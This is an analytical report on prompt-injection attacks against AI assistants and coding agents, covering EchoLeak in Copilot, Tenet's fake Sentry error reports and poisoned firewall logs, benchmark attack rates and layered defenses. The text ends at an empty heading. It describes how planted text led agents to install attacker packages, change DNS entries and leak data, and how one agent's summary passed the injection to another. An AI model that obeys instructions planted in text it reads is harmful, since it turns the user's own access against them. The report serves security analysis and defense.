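United Nations University's *The Silent Threat Lurking in Microsoft 365 Copilot* explains that a *zero-click* attack doesn't require the victim to click a link, download a file or enter a password. EchoLeak still required the employee to ask Copilot a question that made it fetch the email, so someone who never used Copilot was safe. Training staff to distrust suspicious links would not have helped those who did use it, because they had no link to judge.

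According to Ravia, the attack could leak anything the model had been given when it wrote the answer. That included the conversation so far, the documents Copilot had fetched, and details such as the names of the user and the company, but not the whole mailbox. If a manager discussed a planned takeover with Copilot and then asked about parental leave in the same conversation, the answer about leave could carry the name of the takeover target to the attacker. If she had asked about leave in a new conversation, the answer might have leaked only a line of the leave policy.

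A web address can also hold only a limited amount of text, so one answer could probably leak a few facts but not a long document. But the email would have stayed in the mailbox, where later questions could fetch it again.

### Why the severity scores differ

Microsoft rated EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) rated it 7.5 (high). Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces Microsoft's rating, and Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces the NVD's. Both ratings use version 3.1 of CVSS, the scale CodeWall used to rate its Jack & Jill attack.

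The two ratings match on most points. In both, the attack is rated as easy because it works over the internet and needs neither an account nor any action by the victim. Both ratings also put the loss of confidentiality at the highest level and show no effect on availability. They differ on whether the damage reaches beyond the faulty system and whether the attacker can alter any information. The table shows the score the CVSS formula gives for each combination.

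| Reach of the damage | No effect on integrity | Low effect on integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Only the faulty system | 7.5 (NVD) | 8.2 |
| Other systems too | 8.6 | 9.3 (Microsoft) |

Microsoft presumably reasoned that a fault in Copilot exposed emails and files from other services, while the NVD may have treated Copilot and those services as one product. Both views are defensible. Microsoft's integrity rating fits the attack better, because the planted text changed the answer and hid one of its sources. The NVD may have relied on the public description, which mentions only information disclosure (CVEFeed, *CVE-2025-32711*, 2025).

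Companies often use these scores to decide which updates to install first. Here, Microsoft repaired its own servers and companies had nothing to install, so the difference had little practical effect.

### The repair and the absence of known victims

Aim Labs reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft made some repairs by April, completed the fix in May and published its notice on 11 June, the day Aim Labs described the attack. They write that Microsoft now strips embedded images and the link notation used in the attack from outside content. Microsoft also reportedly lets companies keep outside messages away from Copilot in some situations. Keeping those messages out gives more protection than another filter, but it makes Copilot less useful to people who deal mainly with customers.

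Nobody has reported a criminal use of EchoLeak. Microsoft's notice, copied in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), lists the flaw as not exploited. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency also recorded no exploitation in an entry dated 14 June, which GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces. According to Ravia, Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected. Microsoft was well placed to check because the stolen data would have passed through its own Teams service, but its notice doesn't describe how it checked.

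Ravia calls EchoLeak the first practical attack on an application of this kind that criminals could have used. Willison (2025) describes it as an extended version of attacks already seen in a dozen products. The two views are compatible because, according to Ravia, earlier attacks either required the user to point the chatbot at a malicious page or severely limited what the attacker could take. Reddy and Gujral overstate the case when they call EchoLeak a prompt injection "weaponized" to steal data, since only the researchers are known to have used it.

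After Microsoft's repair, two more entries for this type of flaw in its Copilot products appeared on 9 October 2025. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) and INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59286* (2025) have the same 9.3 score and almost the same description as the earlier entry. One concerns Copilot in Word and the other Copilot's chat. Both are too brief to show whether the attacks resembled EchoLeak.

### Who can write to Sentry

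Sentry collects error reports from other companies' software. If a web shop's checkout page fails in a customer's browser, for example, code on the page sends Sentry a report, and the shop's programmers can look up what went wrong. The code needs a project identifier, which Sentry calls a Data Source Name (DSN), to send the report to the right place. The DSN is in the page's source code, so any visitor can find it.

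A DSN is meant to be public, unlike the password that Bain left in its JavaScript by mistake. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) notes that Sentry's documentation calls it safe to publish because it lets people send reports but not read them. This design was reasonable while only people read the reports. A prankster could waste a programmer's time with a false report, but the programmer would probably not run an unfamiliar command just because an error message recommended it.

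Companies now also connect Sentry to coding agents, AI systems that write and repair software. The connector uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking AI systems to outside tools, and lets an agent such as Claude Code or Cursor fetch a project's unresolved errors, including the text each report's sender supplied. Tenet formatted the text of a fake report to look like Sentry's own advice on fixing the error. The agent could not reliably tell this advice from Sentry's real advice, or the fake error from a real crash.

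Sentry was not a compromised tool in this attack. Its software worked as designed, and the outsider controlled only the contents of one report.

### What the agent was allowed to do

A coding agent can read files and run commands on the developer's computer. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* notes that these commands run with the user's permissions. In Tenet's scenario, a developer asks the agent to investigate the errors in Sentry. The agent fetches the fake report and follows its advice to download and run a package from npm, the public registry of JavaScript packages. The package also runs with the developer's permissions, so it could read the cloud keys, GitHub tokens and other secrets on the machine, much as the malware in LiteLLM did.

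Pinning the project's libraries protected many companies from the LiteLLM attack, but it would not necessarily help here, because the agent fetches a new package that was never on the project's list.

A coding agent may ask the developer to approve a command before it runs. NVIDIA calls manual approval the most common way to manage the risk, but warns that people get used to the requests and stop reading them. In this case, many people would approve the command because they have just asked for help with an error and the agent proposes what looks like a diagnostic step.

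### What Tenet demonstrated

In its report of 9 June 2026, Tenet says it found 2,388 exposed organizations and saw more than 100 agents act on planted errors in controlled testing. It also says agents ran its code at organizations ranging from a Fortune 500 company to independent developers. Hackread's *Agentjacking*, using Tenet's figures up to 17 June, reports that this happened at more than 100 organizations, including a technology company worth about $250 billion. The attack worked against Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex, on Windows and macOS and in automated cloud systems.

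Tenet counted 2,388 organizations by finding their DSNs. An outsider could send each of them a fake report, but the attack works only if a coding agent reads it, and no one can tell from a public DSN whether a company has connected one. The figure is therefore a count of possible targets, and it may be low, since any website that uses Sentry in its visitors' browsers has to publish a DSN.

The figure of 100 organizations is much better evidence, because a package that runs can send a signal back to the researchers. But Tenet has not identified the organizations, so outsiders can't check it. According to the software vendor Hyrax (2026), agents ran the code even when their system prompts included instructions to ignore untrusted data.

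Hackread reports that Tenet used a controlled package for validation and that a malicious one could steal keys. The danger to the keys is therefore inferred from the package's permissions, though the inference is safe. It is unclear whether the organizations had agreed to the test. If they had not, Tenet went further than Carroll and Curry did at McDonald's, because it ran its own code on strangers' computers.

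Tenet also claims that the attack is "invisible to every security control", because the developer, the agent and the connector do only what the company has authorized. This may be true of programs that look for stolen passwords or known malware, but the claim is too broad, because Tenet itself released agent-jackstop, a free set of protective settings that blocks the agent's access to all but approved network addresses. Forkast reports that this also blocks the malicious package. Tenet sells software that monitors agents while they run, so it has an interest in persuading companies that their existing tools are not enough.

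### How Sentry and the agent makers replied

Tenet told Sentry about the problem on 3 June, six days before publishing. Hyrax writes that Sentry acknowledged it the same day but declined to fix the underlying cause, calling such a fix "technically not defensible" and pointing out that the companies behind the models run their own protective software. According to Forkast, Sentry had added a filter for one string of text by 12 June. Hackread says the string came from Tenet's demonstration.

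The filter stops a copy of that demonstration, but an attacker can use different words. Tenet argues that the risk extends to any agent that reads outside text through MCP, which one filter at Sentry could not change. Still, Sentry has good reason not to promise more. It can't require a secret key from a visitor's browser, because the visitor could read the key. It also can't easily ban suspicious text, because real error messages often contain commands, file paths and whatever the customer typed.

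Sentry could probably still make the attack harder. Its connector could mark the parts of a report that came from outside and remove formatting that makes them look like Sentry's own advice. A language model could still follow instructions in the marked text, but those instructions would look much less like they came from Sentry.

The makers of the coding agents do not seem to have published a reply to the Sentry finding. Anthropic did fix a different flaw, found by Tenet in Claude Desktop, that let a malicious document send data out of a protected environment. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* reports, citing Tenet, that Anthropic did not give the flaw an entry in the public catalog.

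### Firewall logs and a second AI

At the DEF CON security conference on 9 August 2026, Tenet presented similar attacks through two more services, Cloudflare and Datadog. The Cloudflare attack begins with a request that the firewall correctly blocks but records word for word, including a field that the sender can fill in freely. When an analyst asks an agent to review the blocked requests, the agent mistakes the planted text for a security finding. To fix the supposed problem, it changes the company's DNS entries, which sends the company's web visitors and email to the attacker.

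SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* reports a 90 percent success rate against Claude Code running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 model. If Tenet made only ten attempts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 55 to almost 100 percent. The attack required a connector that let the agent change Cloudflare's settings. An agent that could only read the log might have given the analyst bad advice, but it could not have redirected the company's email.

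Press reports suggested a wider danger than the evidence supports. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* opens by calling half of the Fortune 500 vulnerable. That figure seems to come from the share of those companies that use Cloudflare (42 percent) or Datadog (48 percent), whether or not they have connected an agent. SC Media reports at least 48 organizations with a potentially susceptible Cloudflare setup, including six in the Fortune 500.

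In a new version of the Sentry attack, Sentry's own AI agent, Seer, read the fake report first and included the planted fix in its analysis as its own conclusion. Cursor received the analysis through the connector and ran the attacker's package. This weakens the case for relying on labels, because even if Sentry marks the original report as outside text, the mark can disappear when one model summarizes the report for another.

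### Why a trusted tool can deliver untrusted text

The usual access checks worked in both the Copilot and the Sentry attacks. Microsoft's check confirmed that the employee could read her own mailbox, and the connector gave the coding agent errors from a project it was allowed to see. Neither check established who had written the text. The Drift thieves needed stolen tokens to get customers' records, whereas an attacker using an email or a fake error report can rely on a system that already has permission to read the data.

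The contents of a connected tool come from many people, which is easy to overlook when deciding how far to trust the tool. A mailbox holds messages from both the chief executive and strangers. A Sentry report combines facts that Sentry recorded, such as the time of arrival, with text that anyone could have sent. If the agent treats everything from the tool as equally reliable, it gives an outsider's text the same weight as the company's own records.

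The two attacks differ in what they let an outsider do. Copilot could only write an answer, so Aim Labs had to use that answer to send data out, past the link filter and the list of domains. EchoLeak could disclose information but not change the employee's files. The coding agent could run commands, so Tenet needed no hidden link. A single command could start a program able to copy data, alter code or install something that stayed on the machine.

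Willison calls the combination behind EchoLeak the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious text, and a way to send data out. Removing any one of the three would have prevented the leak. A coding agent can do damage without sending data out, for example by deleting a file or changing a DNS entry. Tenet's rule, which SecurityWeek quotes, is therefore broader and covers any AI that reads outside data it trusts and can act on it.

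Responsibility for the repair also differs. Microsoft controlled the search, the filters, the page that displayed the answer and the Teams service, so it could block the EchoLeak attack without its customers' help. In the other case, Sentry supplies the error reports, another company supplies the agent, sometimes a third supplies the model, and the deployer connects them. Sentry can't verify who writes an error report, and the agent's maker doesn't know which of a customer's tools contain text from outsiders. The deployer can find out which tools do, and can also decide whether an agent that reads error reports needs permission to install software.

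## How often current models follow planted instructions, and what lowers the rate

The danger of letting an AI system read outsiders' text depends partly on how often its model follows instructions planted in that text. In one benchmark, as of November 2026, planted instructions succeeded 2.4 percent of the time against the most resistant model and 91.4 percent of the time against the least resistant.

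### Attacks planted in office work

These figures come from *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark that gives AI agents long office tasks, such as analyzing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. Its creator, PromptArmor, is a security company that shares its name with one of the detectors tested on résumés. The company took the tasks from GDPval, OpenAI's collection of tasks from real occupations, and added planted instructions modeled on attacks its researchers had found. The benchmark measures whether an attacker succeeds in causing serious harm, such as stealing data, holding files for ransom or changing a system without authorization.

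The table shows ten of the 22 models, with PromptArmor's 95 percent margins of error.

| Model | Developer | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 2.4% ± 2.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4.3% ± 2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 7.6% ± 3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 10.0% ± 4.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 10.0% ± 4.2 |
| Muse Wonder | Meta | 15.2% ± 5.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 33.3% ± 6.7 |
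| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 33.3% ± 6.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 50.0% ± 7.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | 91.4% ± 4.0 |

The 21 models PromptArmor tested before it added Carbon averaged 34.9 percent. All the published rates are consistent with 210 runs per model, which would make Carbon's 2.4 percent five successful attacks. A few more or fewer would change the order at the top, so the benchmark doesn't establish that Carbon is safer than Argon. The gap between either of them and Grok 4.5 is far too large to be due to chance.

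PromptArmor has a commercial interest in high attack success rates because it sells security against such attacks. It designed the attacks in the test and advertises the high rates as a merit of the benchmark. It also calls FrontierBreach the only known benchmark in which any attack worked on Carbon. This commercial interest affects the level of the rates more than the ranking of the models, because weaker attacks would have produced lower rates for every model.

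### What the laboratories and an outside competition found

AI laboratories publish their own figures, mostly in *system cards*, the safety documents that accompany new models. Schneier's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results from Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5. In a test of indirect prompt injection by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given one attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2 percent of the time, and attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 percent of the time. The 15-attempt rate was 16.5 percent for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic also reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

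Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026) reports Google's claim that no attack in Gray Swan's benchmark succeeded against Carbon and that 0.7 percent succeeded against Argon.

OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-5.5, a predecessor of Astra. Its April 2026 card gave a single score for known attacks arriving through connected tools, according to VentureBeat's comparison of the laboratories' safety documents. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8, published a month later, covered four settings (tool use, coding, operating a computer and browsing) and showed how the rate of successful attacks rose with repeated attempts. A model can do well against known attacks because its developer trained it on them, so OpenAI's score is weak evidence of how GPT-5.5 would handle new ones.

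The closest thing to an independent test is a public competition that Gray Swan designed with the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart CAISI, and laboratories including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Dziemian (2026) reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to get 13 models, acting as agents, to do something harmful without giving the user any hint of it in their final answer. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both of those models have since had successors. The institutes' involvement makes the result more credible than a laboratory's own, although laboratories whose models were tested also helped design the competition.

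Another security vendor found much higher rates. *ENT-IPI Bench* (Cohen and Simon Segal, 2026) tested eight models as company agents in 147 scenarios, and every model failed in most of them.

### Why the figures are not comparable

Attacks on Opus 5 have a success rate of 0.2 percent on one test and 10.0 percent on another. Both figures can be correct, because the rate depends on the attacks used as well as the model.

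The choice of attacks probably matters most. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier competition in which people made 1.8 million attacks on agents built on 22 models, and about 60,000 (3 percent) succeeded. The organizers then used these attacks to build a benchmark, where the success rate was almost 100 percent. Either figure alone would mislead a reader about how safe the agents are. FrontierBreach likewise builds on attacks that had already worked somewhere, while the competitions counted every attempt, including crude first tries.

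How often attacks succeed also depends on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in Anthropic's coding test, but that a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time when the model operated a computer through its screen. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6 percent.

Tests also define success differently. Gray Swan's competition required attackers to hide the harm from the user, which excludes attacks that worked but left an obvious trace. Some tests include the safeguards a laboratory adds around its model, while others cover the model alone. PromptArmor ran every model at medium reasoning effort, a setting that made a large difference to GPT-5 mini in the résumé experiments.

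Comparisons between models within one test are more useful. Opus 5 did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both Gray Swan's benchmark and FrontierBreach, so a company choosing between them has some reason to trust that ranking. Neither test measures what share of attacks would succeed against the company's own system.

### From one attempt to thirty

A low rate per attempt gives limited comfort, because an attacker can send another email. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is then

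1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p at 2.4 percent, 30 attempts give 1 − 0.976³⁰, or about 52 percent. With Astra's 7.6 percent, they give about 91 percent.

This calculation assumes that the FrontierBreach rates are per attempt, but PromptArmor labels its results "k=5", which may mean that each test was run five times and the results averaged. In that case the calculation stands. The label may instead mean that a model failed a test if any of five attempts worked. Carbon's chance per attempt would then be about 0.5 percent, and the chance that at least one of 30 attempts works would be about 14 percent.

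Attempts are also seldom independent. A model that ignores a planted instruction once will probably ignore the same words again, so repeating a failed attack adds little to its chance of success. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack succeeded against that model 4.7 percent of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 38 percent after ten tries and 99 percent after a hundred, but the measured rates were 33.6 and 63 percent.

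But an attacker who learns from each failure, keeping the wording that came closest and changing the rest, can succeed more often than the formula predicts. Researchers who tailored their attacks to 12 published defenses got past most of them more than 90 percent of the time, although most of those defenses had attack success rates near zero in the originally reported results. Defenders can also learn from failed attacks. David C recommends watching for failed tool calls, because an attacker usually has to refine an attack before it works.

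Dependence also matters when an attacker sends one text to 30 companies that use the same model. If each attempt has a 2.4 percent chance of success, the expected number of successes is 0.72, whether or not the outcomes are independent. But if they are completely dependent, there is a 2.4 percent chance that all 30 companies are harmed and a 97.6 percent chance that none are. Someone responsible for a single company may not care about the difference, but an insurer or a regulator should.

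### Training and filters

Developers can train a model on documents with planted instructions and reward it for carrying on with the user's task. There is good evidence that models have become more resistant. On Gray Swan's test with 15 attempts, the attack success rate fell from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8 to 2.0 percent for Opus 5. On FrontierBreach, it fell from 33.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 7.6 percent for Astra, and from 91.4 percent for Grok 4.5 to 33.3 percent for Grok 4.7.

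Newer models are not always safer. The rate rose from 31.4 percent for Moonshot's Kimi K3 to 50.0 percent for its K3.1 Pro. Anthropic's Fable 5.2, released in November, did no better than Opus 5, released in July. These comparisons can't isolate the effect of training against injection, since successive models differ in many other ways.

A more resistant coding agent can still follow an attack written specifically for it. In October 2026, researchers at Forever Security tested instruction files of the kind that coding agents read automatically. OpenAI's Codex installed a malicious package in more than 90 percent of attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026). The researchers called Anthropic's Claude Code much harder to fool, but it followed a file they wrote for it about half the time. The attack that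 worked on Claude Code looked nothing like the one on Codex.

Filters check text before the model reads it or after the model answers. A filter can easily catch a copied attack, but an attacker can reword it, and the general-purpose detectors tested on résumés missed most hidden keywords. Laboratories often report the combined effect of all their safeguards, so it is hard to say how much filters contribute. For Opus 4.6 operating a computer, safeguards reduced the attack success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6 to 57.1 percent. For Opus 4.8 in the browser, they reduced the attack success rate from 31.5 to 0.5 percent. Those browser safeguards came with Anthropic's extension, so a company that built its own browser agent on the same model would not have had them.

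Google DeepMind (2025) recommends combining training, filters and limits on the whole system. If a filter misses 10 percent of attacks and the model follows 5 percent of the rest, 0.5 percent succeed. The true figure could be much higher, because a request that looks like ordinary business may get past both the filter and the model.

### Permissions, approval and separation

Other defenses are designed on the assumption that the model will sometimes follow planted instructions, and they limit what it can do when that happens. Attack success rates don't capture their value well, because blocking an assistant from sending email limits the harm it can do without making it any harder to deceive.

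The simplest measure is to remove permissions. David C relays a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing a party's text should have no more privileges than that party. While reading a résumé, the hiring assistant could then do only what the applicant could do, such as update her own contact details, and could not open other applicants' files. Conventional software has to enforce this by withdrawing the tools as soon as outside text enters the conversation, because a system prompt instruction to be careful would leave the decision to the model under attack.

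A company can also require a person to approve any action that is high-stakes or hard to reverse. This fails when people stop reading the requests, a weakness NVIDIA describes. In Gray Swan's competition, attackers also caused harm while the agent's final answer looked normal, so a reviewer who sees only the model's own summary may approve the wrong thing. Ordinary code should copy the actual recipient, attachment and text directly from the pending action onto the approval screen.

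The most thorough approach separates the component that reads untrusted text from the one that acts. David C cites work by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich as one of the first major publications on preventing injection through design. In a simple version for the hiring assistant, one model receives the recruiter's request but never a résumé. It writes a plan to score every applicant, sort the scores and invite the top three. A second model reads each résumé but has no tools and may return only a number from 1 to 10. Ordinary code carries out the plan.

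Separation protects actions better than judgments. A command in a résumé to email the applicant database to a stranger now fails, because the reading model can't send email and the plan contains no such step. But a command to award ten points may still work, because the reading model is supposed to supply the score. Separation is also less effective if the reading model can return free text, because a summary can carry the planted instruction to the next model, as happened with Sentry's agent Seer.

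### Keeping private data, untrusted text and an outbound channel apart

Willison's "lethal trifecta" implies that no agent should combine private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out. Adversa AI's *Gemini Agent Security Risks* applies this rule to a single session. An agent could therefore work with private data in one session and read strangers' web pages in another, provided that nothing carries over.

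The most useful assistants need access to private data, untrusted text and an outbound channel. A recruiter wants one that reads an applicant's email, checks the applicant's file and the interviewers' calendars, and replies with a time. Without the private data, the assistant can't see who is free, and without the untrusted text, it can't read the email. Without the outbound channel, it can only draft a reply for a person to check and send. Drafting is often the easiest compromise, but checking 200 drafts a day at 20 seconds each takes more than an hour, and a recruiter who spends less time on each may miss a bad one.

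Restricting an agent's access to data and tools barely affects some tasks. For example, researching competitors on the public web doesn't require personnel files, and salary analysis can be done without web access.

Limiting the domains an agent can contact doesn't always prevent data theft, because attackers can send data through an approved domain. Days after the launch of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, PromptArmor found a way to steal users' files. According to VentureBeat, a planted document made the agent send the files out through Anthropic's own domain, which the agent's protected environment allowed. EchoLeak had earlier bypassed a list of approved domains in a similar way. Adversa AI writes that Google has blocked data leaks from Gemini through images but has acknowledged that a version requiring the user to click a link remains unfixed.

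### Whether the problem can be solved within the model

Optimists point to how quickly models are improving. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code at Anthropic, called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" in a post quoted by Willison (2026), and The Decoder ran a headline suggesting that the model may have solved the problem for browsers. If laboratories keep halving the rate, planted text could become a tolerable business risk. Companies already accept and manage the risk that employees will sometimes fall for fraudulent emails.

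David C doubts that this kind of improvement will ever solve prompt injection, because training, filters and labels all impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't have one. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved. Schneier thinks prevention is impossible in general but is improving in specific cases.

David C fears that as companies add language models to most of their software, prompt injection will cause a wave of breaches like the one SQL injection caused. Researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, but companies left the databases behind their websites unprotected for years, and attacks peaked around 2010. Better defaults then made the fault rare. He sees no equivalent of the parameterized query to end a wave of prompt injection. CodeWall's reports on McKinsey and Bain, published a few months after his article,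 suggest that some systems stay exposed for decades even when a complete remedy exists.

The two sides mostly disagree about what would count as solving the problem. Optimists can accept a small failure rate, but security engineers want a guarantee that holds against an attacker who keeps trying. At Opus 5's failure rate of 0.2 percent, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 350 independent attempts, and sending email costs almost nothing. The analogy with employees is also imperfect, because a fraudulent email that fools one employee may not fool the next, while thousands of companies may run the same model. Both competitions found attacks that worked across many tasks and several models.

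The measurements so far support the optimists' view that the rate is falling, but also David C's view that there is no guarantee against failure. No test has established a rate of zero. Finding no failures in the 129 browser scenarios would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3 percent, even if those scenarios were a random sample of all possible ones. That rate may be acceptable for a tool that suggests meeting times, but an agent that can pay invoices needs limits enforced outside the model.

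### Criminal use in 2026

The evidence of criminal use in 2026 is stronger for attempts than for losses. The most concrete case comes from Forever Security, which found a planted instruction file on a customer's computer. The file was disguised as ordinary engineering guidelines and was written to make the coding agent Codex install a package from a known malware campaign. Forever's software stopped it, but nobody knew how the file had got there. Forever's tests suggest that Codex might well have followed the instructions, though the company has a commercial interest in that result because it sells the software that stopped the attack.

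Criminals have also planted text on websites, as Google's study of public pages found earlier in the year. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found sites with hidden text meant to steer AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. The hidden text proves its author's intent, but counting such pages can't show whether any agent paid. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for the technique. If those tools spread, attackers will no longer need to know how to write an effective instruction.

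Other attackers put the instructions in software that companies install for their agents. The vendor Ox Security examined 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. Of the connectors it flagged as suspicious, 22 percent contained prompt injection or tampered tool descriptions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*. Of the flagged *agent skills*, which are packaged instructions that teach an agent a task, 26 percent did, and 44 percent told the agent to send data out. These percentages apply only to flagged components, and some of the flagged skills may send data out for a legitimate purpose.

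A successful attack of this kind could easily go unrecorded. If an agent emails a file to a stranger, the mail server logs a message from an authorized account, and the investigator may never learn which document the agent had just read. David C recommends that companies log the model's full input and output along with every tool call. Without these records, a company that finds its data for sale may wrongly blame a stolen password.

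## What the cases have in common and where they differ

In seven of the ten cases, nobody had to deceive a language model to gain access. Only two of the ten cases have confirmed theft victims.

| Case | Way in | Model deceived? | Within reach | Who found the way in | Confirmed harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McHire | Test account with a weak password, then a missing authorization check | No, an attempt failed | Applicants' contact details and chats | Two researchers | Researchers saw five applicants' details |
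| Jack & Jill | Login test mode left on, then two faulty endpoints | No, attempts failed | Administrator rights in a client's account | CodeWall | No known misuse |
| Lilli (McKinsey) | Endpoint without a login, then SQL injection | No | Chats, document passages and system prompts, by CodeWall's account | CodeWall | No known misuse |
| X Portal (BCG) | Endpoint that ran anyone's database commands | No | A data warehouse, including write access | CodeWall | No known misuse |
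| Pyxis (Bain) | Password in public web code, then SQL injection | No | Purchase data, chatbot conversations, access tokens | CodeWall | No known misuse |
| Mercor | Tampered LiteLLM library | No | Not fully known | Criminals | Some experts' personal data affected |
| Drift | Access tokens stolen from the vendor | No | Customers' Salesforce records, a few mailboxes | Criminals | At least 22 companies affected |
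| Résumés | Hidden text in an applicant's file | In experiments | The applicant's own score or rank | Applicants | None measured |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Email from a stranger | Yes | Whatever Copilot had read for its answer | Aim Labs | No known misuse |
| Sentry | Fake error report | Yes | Files and keys on a programmer's computer | Tenet | Tenet reports running its own code at over 100 organizations; no known criminal use |

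The harm at Mercor became clearer in June. In its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), dated 25 June, the company told some of the specialists it recruits that the incident had affected their personal information. Mercor (2026) also announced that "only a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts had sensitive information affected, and that it had no evidence of fraud. That subset could still be many people, since the 40,000 alleged in one of the lawsuits would be 0.8 percent of five million. Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that Australian police have since charged two men alleged to belong to TeamPCP, the group linked to the tampered library.

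### The recurring failures

Most cases involved more than one failure, so the counts below add up to twenty, more than the number of cases. The last column leaves out CodeWall's four cases because one company's search methods may have shaped them.

| Failure | Cases | Count | Without CodeWall's cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excessive permissions | Lilli, X Portal, Pyxis, Mercor, Drift, Sentry | 6 | 3 |
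| Missing login or authorization check | McHire, Jack & Jill, Lilli, X Portal, Pyxis | 5 | 1 |
| Credentials exposed or held by a supplier | Pyxis, Mercor, Drift | 3 | 2 |
| Untrusted text treated as instruction | Résumés, Copilot, Sentry | 3 | 3 |
| Leftover test account or setting | McHire, Jack & Jill | 2 | 1 |
| Instructions stored where an intruder can alter them | Lilli | 1 | 0 |

Two of these classifications are debatable. Pyxis counts as a missing check because, according to CodeWall, any logged-in user could create accounts and change Bain's staff directory without further authorization, but the agent had already entered by then. Mercor counts under excessive permissions because LiteLLM's developers ran a security scanner in an environment that held their publishing tokens, but nobody outside Mercor knows whether Mercor's own permissions were too broad. Without these two, the top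 counts would be five and four.

Excessive permissions rarely let an intruder in, but they determine how much the intruder can take or change afterwards. They probably come first in the table because they cause no trouble in daily use. An endpoint that records searches works just as well if its database account can also read every chat, and a programmer who narrows the account's rights risks breaking something. An endpoint without a login also works for its intended users. Ordinary testing checks that a program does what it should, so it won't reveal either fault.

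Test accounts and settings are easy to forget for the same reason. The McHire account dated from 2019, six years before the researchers guessed its password. CodeWall only suspects that Bain's published password also came from development work. If it did, that count would rise to three.

Companies also repeatedly failed to cancel keys that they knew had leaked. The Trivy team missed some in March 2026, which let the attackers reach LiteLLM. LiteLLM's developers made a similar mistake in May, when they accidentally published a settings file containing the master key to an internal tool that runs AI agents. They removed the file but didn't cancel the key. In October, Martin reports, an attacker used the key to obtain an access token for all of LiteLLM's code repositories on GitHub, and then released a version that stole users' credentials.

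Users downloaded that version about 49,000 times in the roughly two hours it was available. No organization has publicly confirmed a breach from the October release.

In five of the cases, a system acted on outside input as a command. Three belong to the category of untrusted text treated as instruction, and the other two, at McKinsey and Bain, involved SQL injection. Of these two kinds of flaw, only SQL injection has a complete fix.

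### Whether these are ordinary security failures

Several security specialists see such cases as ordinary security failures rather than AI failures. Edward Kiledjian, in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform*, describes the Lilli break-in as "a conventional application security failure on a platform that happens to run AI workloads". He considers the phrase "AI platform hack" effective marketing. Rajat Rai, a security director at the Indian sports platform Dream11, told The Stack that the fault "wasn't an AI vulnerability at its core". D'Angelo argues more generally that much of what people call AI security is still the security of software, data and settings.

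One can test this claim by imagining each system with an ordinary program in place of the language model. If the attack would still have worked, the way in did not depend on the model. The attack would still have worked in seven of the ten cases: McHire, Jack & Jill, the three consultancies, Mercor and Drift.

The Copilot and Sentry attacks needed a model that would follow instructions in a stranger's text. Résumés fall between these attacks and those that need no such model, because hidden keywords would also have fooled older search programs.

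The distinction matters for how a company spends its security budget, because a perfect filter against prompt injection would not have stopped any of the seven ordinary attacks, and a company with flawless logins, permission checks and passwords could still have lost data through Copilot.

Jon Iwry of the Wharton business school's Accountable AI Lab takes the opposite view in *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026). He argues that generative AI introduces risks that traditional security practices cannot address. His examples are Lilli and Sears Home Services, an American repair company. The researcher Jeremiah Fowler found three Sears databases with no password, containing 3.7 million chat transcripts and 1.4 million audio recordings from the company's chatbots and voice agents.

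Neither example supports Iwry's claim about the cause. A password would have protected the Sears databases, and he himself calls the exposure a familiar failure. His argument about the consequences is stronger, since the way both companies used AI gave them more to lose.

### What AI added

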